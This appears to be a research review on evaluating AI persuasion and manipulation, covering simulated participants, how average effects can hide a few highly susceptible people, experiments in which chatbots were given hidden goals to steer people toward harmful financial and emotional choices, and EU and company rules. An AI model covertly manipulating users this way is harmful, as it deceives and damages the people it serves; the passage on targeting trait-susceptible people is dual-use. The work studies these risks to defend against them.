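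This may need the fewest people. If the interaction is as large as the one Ebersole and colleagues found, about 310 participants would give 80% power. If the AI's strong and weak arguments differed only half as much as theirs, the study would need about 1,250 participants, who would cost £5,000 on top of the pretest. Controlling the arguments would be harder, because a model restricted to weak ones may improve them when a participant objects. It would therefore be sensible to test single messages first and move on to conversations once the effect has appeared.

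### Why simulated people can't replace participants yet

If language models could stand in for participants, a team could simulate thousands of people with any personality for very little money. The best results for average effects are encouraging. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who used language models to forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples. The forecasts were too large but correlated strongly with the real effects.

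Differences between people are harder to simulate. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that simulated samples can vary less than real ones and fail to reproduce differences between subgroups. One reason may be that a model reacts to the whole prompt. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that adding an intervention can change what kind of person the model simulates, even when the description of that person stays fixed. The simulated treatment and control groups then contain different kinds of people, so comparing them no longer isolates the effect of the intervention.

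Simulating people's answers realistically does not guarantee accurate estimates of a message's effect either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large, around 9 points compared with 4.4 for the regressions. Giving the models examples from similar respondents produced the most accurate individual answers but made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 cases. The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

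Simulated people can also respond to the wrong things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people on an online forum who had said which replies changed their view. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested a persuader that just repeated that the claim was true or false. It shifted one kind of simulated person by 7.6 points more, on a 0–100 scale, than GPT-5's arguments did. Among six persuaders, it ranked second with that simulator, first with another and last with a third, which the researchers built to update its beliefs more gradually. An evaluator who used simulated people to rank models could be ranking them by their effect on a particular simulator.

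Simulations of personality differences can simply reproduce the assumptions built into them. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) used a formula to turn each simulated person's assigned agreeableness and neuroticism into a score for openness to influence, and gave the model that score. People with higher scores then changed their ratings more. This confirms that the model followed its instructions, but it is no evidence that agreeable humans are easier to persuade.

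Cohen and colleagues compared assigned personalities with real ones. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations in which an AI negotiated with a job candidate or had a reason to withhold information, then put 290 people in the same situations. In the simulated job negotiations, extraversion and agreeableness had the strongest effects. Among humans, it mattered more whether the AI revealed its reasoning. The lack of disagreeable participants could explain part of this difference, and the study measured negotiation results and impressions of the AI, not changes of opinion. Still, a model told to play a highly agreeable person may act out the trait more consistently than any agreeable person would.

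Simulations are useful for finding faults in a design or narrowing down a long list of arguments before a pretest. Before trusting them on trait differences, researchers would have to check that they correctly predict results for people high and low in each trait, using a human experiment that the model could not have seen in training. That requires new experiments that record traits, so for now simulations still depend on the data they are supposed to replace.

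## Average persuasion and the most susceptible people

The average persuasive effect is useful to a company comparing two models or a regulator forecasting votes. But even in a study large enough to measure trait differences, it can mislead a team trying to prevent serious harm, because the average can be small while the effect on a few people is very large.

### Two ways to get the same average

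Suppose an AI moves people by 3.9 points on average. Everyone might move by 3.9 points, or 5% of people might move by 40 points and the rest by 2 (0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9).

| | Even pattern | Concentrated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| People per 1,000 who cross the midpoint of the scale | 39 | 39 |
| People per 1,000 who move 30 points or more | 0 | 50 |

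The middle row assumes that opinions are spread evenly below the midpoint, with 10 of every 1,000 voters at each point from 10 to 50. In the even pattern, the 39 people within 3.9 points of the midpoint cross it. In the concentrated pattern, 39 people also cross, 20 of whom have moved 40 points and 19 of whom have moved 2. A regulator counting votes would therefore make the same forecast for both patterns. The forecasts would differ if opinions were bunched together. The even pattern would change more votes if most opponents were within a few points of the midpoint, and the concentrated pattern would change more if most were 30 points away.

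The difference between the patterns matters much more for preventing harm. A shift of 40 points could lead someone who doubts an investment scheme to put their savings into it. Suppose a rival model moves everyone by 5 points. It is more persuasive on average than a model with the concentrated pattern, but it moves nobody by 30 points, so a company that treated the higher average as the greater danger would restrict the wrong model.

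### Why an experiment can't pick out the 5%

Let $Y_i(1)$ be the rating that person $i$ would give after talking to the AI, and $Y_i(0)$ the rating the same person would give after a neutral chat. The AI's effect on that person is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Each participant has only one of the two conversations, so one of these ratings is always missing.

The change between a person's first and second ratings is a poor measure of how susceptible that person is. Suppose that ratings drift at random between the two surveys, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and that the AI has the concentrated pattern. If 1,000 people talk to it, about 75 will report moving 30 points or more. About 37 of them will belong to the susceptible 5%, and the other 38 will be ordinary participants whose answers happened to drift upwards. A 30-point cutoff will also miss 13 of the 50 susceptible people, because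 their answers drifted downwards. If researchers interviewed the 75 biggest movers to find out what made them susceptible, about half of the people they interviewed would not be susceptible.

### What groups, spread and repetition reveal

Subgroup averages can help identify susceptible people if some measured characteristic is more common among them. Suppose half of the susceptible 5% are in the top fifth of scores on a trait. Susceptible people would then have to score about one standard deviation higher on average than everyone else, which is a large gap for a personality trait. One in eight people in the top fifth would be susceptible, and the average effect in that group would be 6.75 points, compared with 3.2 for the other four-fifths. A team could detect this difference with a large enough sample, but it still wouldn't know whether everyone in the top fifth moved by about 7 points or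 an eighth of them moved by 40.

The spread of ratings offers another clue. If everyone moves by the same amount, the AI group's ratings should be as spread out as the control group's. If some people move much further than others, the spread will usually change:

$$\text{Var}(Y(1)) = \text{Var}(Y(0)) + \text{Var}(\tau) + 2\,\text{Cov}(Y(0), \tau)$$

The effects in the concentrated pattern have a standard deviation of 8.3 points. If the control group's ratings have a standard deviation of 20, and susceptibility is unrelated to the rating someone would otherwise give, the AI group's standard deviation will be 21.6.

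The difficulty is the covariance, which no experiment of this kind can measure because it involves both of a person's ratings. Suppose one person would otherwise be at 20 and another at 60, and the AI moves both to 80. The effects are 60 and 20 points, but the spread has shrunk to nothing. Without an assumption about the covariance, the two standard deviations, $\sigma_1$ in the AI group and $\sigma_0$ in the control group, only set limits:

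$$|\sigma_1 - \sigma_0| \;\le\; \text{SD}(\tau) \;\le\; \sigma_1 + \sigma_0$$

In the example, the standard deviation of the effects could be anywhere from 1.6 to 41.6 points. The effects must therefore vary if the spreads differ, but they can also vary when the spreads are equal.

Comparing the number of extreme changes in each group can also help tell the two patterns apart. With the same random drift, about 30 of every 1,000 people in the control group would move up by 30 points or more. In the AI group, about 51 would do so under the even pattern and 75 under the concentrated one. This comparison assumes that the AI doesn't make people's answers more or less erratic. It takes almost no extra work, since evaluators already have the ratings and could publish their full distribution for each group.

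Of these methods, only repeated conversations can reveal much about a particular person. Suppose researchers measure each participant's opinions on 20 topics over several weeks. For each participant, they randomly choose ten topics on which the AI argues for a view. For the other ten, the AI chats about something else. The difference between a person's average opinion change on the two sets of topics has a standard error of about 7 points, so someone the AI typically moves by 40 points would stand out from someone it moves by 2.

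That works only if susceptibility carries over from one topic to another. A person may be easy to persuade about vitamins but hard to persuade about immigration. People might also learn from early conversations to resist the AI, or to trust it more. Talk2AI held repeated conversations but included no neutral ones for comparison, so it could not distinguish people who were easy to persuade from people who tended to report large changes.

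### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Published evaluations rarely report any of this. The Google DeepMind study behind the manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro does more than most to measure harm, but its measures don't show how large the biggest individual effects are.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting information. They consider it harmful even when it fails, so they measure attempts separately from results. They ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants discussed a national policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

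The researchers gave the AI a hidden goal in two conditions, telling it to use manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive anyone in the other. A second language model checked the AI's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

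More than tripling the rate of manipulative cues made no detectable difference to what people in the policy experiments believed or did. In finance, instructing the AI to manipulate people led more of them to strengthen their existing beliefs, while in health it led more of them to switch sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that changed people less, but the AI may have used them because someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that the appeals backfired. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore no substitute for measuring effects on people.

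The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, relative to information cards that favoured one side. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the gap. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because the comparisons pooled the AI groups with the control group. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These results show that people in India behaved differently in the experiment, but not that the AI affected them differently.

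Akbulut and colleagues report how many people switched sides or became surer of their view, not how many points the average person moved. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having switched, just like someone who moves from 10 to 90. The even and concentrated patterns in the invented example produce the same number of switches, so they can't be told apart by counting switches, although counting people seems closer to what a safety team needs than an average does. They report no results by personality and leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future research.

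### Harmful choices about money and emotions

A smaller experiment did measure personality. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each person faced three situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with hidden subscription costs or a strategy of self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI for at least ten turns.

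The AI was always GPT-4o, with one of three sets of instructions. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version secretly promoted one of the harmful options. A third version did the same using a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, including from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral AI | Manipulative AI | Manipulative AI with tactics |
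|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

Giving the AI a hidden goal raised the rate of harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both areas, and also giving it the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. In the financial conversations, 87% of participants found the manipulative AI helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive when describing their impressions. Evaluators therefore can't find susceptible people by asking who felt manipulated.

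Sabour and colleagues found that none of the Big Five traits significantly predicted whether people made better or worse choices. Lower self-esteem was associated with worse financial choices (p = 0.03), and a stronger sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms was associated with better emotional choices (p = 0.008). But these were the only two significant results among 54 tests, which covered 27 personal and situational factors in each area, and chance alone would produce two or three.

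The analysis also can't show who is vulnerable to manipulation, because it estimated one relationship between each trait and people's choices across all three versions of the AI. If people with low self-esteem made worse choices even after talking to the neutral AI, the result would look the same as if they were easier to manipulate.

The null results also don't rule out an important role for personality. For financial decisions, the confidence interval for openness extends to a worsening of about 0.13 per point of the trait, on an outcome scale from −1 to 1. If the researchers scored the questionnaire on its usual seven-point scale, two people three points apart in openness could differ by almost 0.4, about two-thirds of the manipulative AI's overall effect. All three versions of the AI received the participant's Big Five scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether having those scores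 made manipulation easier.

The spread of the ratings gives mixed evidence on whether everyone responded alike. In the financial scenarios, people rated the option the AI was secretly promoting 1.3 points higher, out of 10, after talking to the manipulative version than after talking to the neutral one. The standard deviations were almost identical, at 2.73 and 2.71, which is consistent with people shifting by similar amounts but doesn't prove that they did. In the emotional scenarios, ratings of the best option were much more spread out after the manipulative conversations, with a standard deviation of 2.78 against 1.83. Taken at face value, this means the effects varied between people. But the spread already differed between the two groups before the conversations (2.64 against 2.19), and the neutral AI had made its group's ratings more alike by recommending the good option.

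### What current rules require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned several manipulative and exploitative uses of AI since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

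Personality isn't on the AI Act's list of protected vulnerabilities. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the list narrowly. They include people in extreme poverty, migrants, and in some cases people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt, but exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Someone who exploits a lonely or unusually trusting person could still break Article 5(1)(a), and the guidelines give the example of an AI that tailors highly persuasive messages to personal data or exploits "other individual vulnerabilities". But ordinary persuasion remains legal if the system is transparent, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

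Article 5 concerns harm to particular people or groups, so a low average effect on the public is a weak defence. If a chatbot pushes a few elderly users into fraudulent investments, it doesn't matter that most users ignored it. The guidelines add that a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a child or a disabled person.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An average effect is relevant to large populations, but much less relevant to a minister or a laboratory's head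 of security, because the risk then depends on whether the AI can persuade that one person.

The code also requires companies to test a model with elicitation at least as good as that of the people who might realistically misuse it. It doesn't mention personality questionnaires, but it seems clear that a test without psychological profiles falls short if a fraudster or a campaign would have them for its targets. This strengthens the case for including a condition with profiles in tests of a model's maximum persuasiveness.

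Google added harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a critical level for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory and doesn't specify how large a change, in points or share of people, would count as substantial. A small effect on millions of people and a devastating effect on thousands might both qualify, but only the first would reliably show up in an average.

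OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework had set risk thresholds for persuasion since its first version in December 2023, but the company preferred to handle it through rules on how people may use its models, such as limits on political campaigning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, on the grounds that researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Both documents are older than Google's, and either company may have changed its approach since.

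### Personality, age and circumstances

The traits in the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) and the Big Five would help protect people if they identified those at risk better than age, illness, isolation or money troubles do. No study here makes that comparison properly. Sabour and colleagues came closest, and found that neither the Big Five, nor age, nor social support significantly predicted people's choices. Unemployed people and others without full- or part-time work tended to make worse financial choices than full-time workers, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness and anyone under 18, so the comparison left out many of the people the law is meant to protect.

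There are also reasons to start with circumstances. How much a person could be harmed depends on more than how easily they change their mind:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance of exposure} \times \text{chance of a harmful decision} \times \text{severity}$$

Suppose a dishonest chatbot persuades 6% of very agreeable people and 4% of others to give up £1,000. The expected harm is then 50% higher for very agreeable people. People deep in debt may be just as hard to persuade as anyone else, but without the £1,000 they could lose their home. If losing the money is ten times as bad for them as for someone with savings, their expected harm is ten times as high. A persuasion evaluation that measured only changes of opinion would not detect this difference.

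According to the ELM, careful thinking requires ability as well as motivation. Illness, grief or exhaustion can reduce a person's ability to concentrate, which is a reason not to rely on stable traits. Someone who scored high on a need for cognition questionnaire a year earlier may examine a tax proposal closely and still accept bad advice the week after a bereavement.

Personality traits could still help identify the most susceptible people within a vulnerable group. Not every older person is easy to defraud, and only some have the reduced cognitive capacity that the guidelines mention. If need for cognition predicted which older users checked a chatbot's claims, a company could design protection for those who don't. This hypothesis would need to be tested among older users, because results from a general panel would be weak evidence about them.

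Information from real use could fill some of the gaps. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a July meeting, the European Commission's AI Office discussed using such information to complement tests before release. Complaints and incident reports could reveal severe cases too rare to detect in an experiment with a few thousand people. But they can't show how many of the people in these cases would have made the same decision without the AI, and people who never realise that an AI manipulated them won't complain.

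### The ethics of finding out who is susceptible

Researchers can't ethically recruit the most vulnerable people and try to manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues regard causing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, so the funds and supplements in their study were fictitious, and participants had to pass a quiz on its true purpose afterwards. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with illnesses to avoid distressing them. Because of these sensible precautions, the evidence comes from people and situations chosen to be safe, and a low rate of harm is poor evidence about riskier cases, such as a depressed teenager talking to a chatbot at night.

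A compromise is to study vulnerable people without trying to harm them. An AI could try to persuade older participants to adopt a useful habit, such as checking a caller's identity, and researchers could measure whether it persuades some of them much more than others. They could also test protections, for example by comparing a chatbot that gives a warning with one that doesn't. These experiments would need cautious interpretation, because people who readily accept good advice may not be the ones who accept bad advice. Participants would also have to be able to give informed consent, which excludes some of those at greatest risk.

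Publishing the results creates a different problem, because a list of traits that make people easy to persuade can also be used to choose targets. Sabour and colleagues considered this risk but published the prompts for their manipulative AI, reasoning that a hidden goal was enough for the AI to manipulate people and that the more elaborate prompt added little. They release their data only on request, and anyone requesting it must provide a justification and agree on how it will be used.

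Even a weak predictor can be more useful to an attacker than to a defender. In the earlier example, the top fifth on a trait contains half of the susceptible people, but seven in eight of its members aren't susceptible. A company that restricted its chatbot for that fifth would inconvenience many people and still leave half of the susceptible ones unprotected. A fraudster, however, doesn't need to find every susceptible person. A fraudster who contacted only the top fifth would reach a susceptible person one time in eight instead of one time in twenty, so each message would be two and a half times as productive.

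The risk of misuse complicates the case for publishing trait scores from every evaluation. Average effects for broad groups reveal little that a manipulator could use, and other researchers need them to combine studies. Full conversations labelled with personality scores and changes of opinion are riskier, because someone could train a model on them to exploit particular kinds of people. Evaluators could publish the group results and ratings, and share the labelled conversations only with researchers who agree to restrictions on their use.
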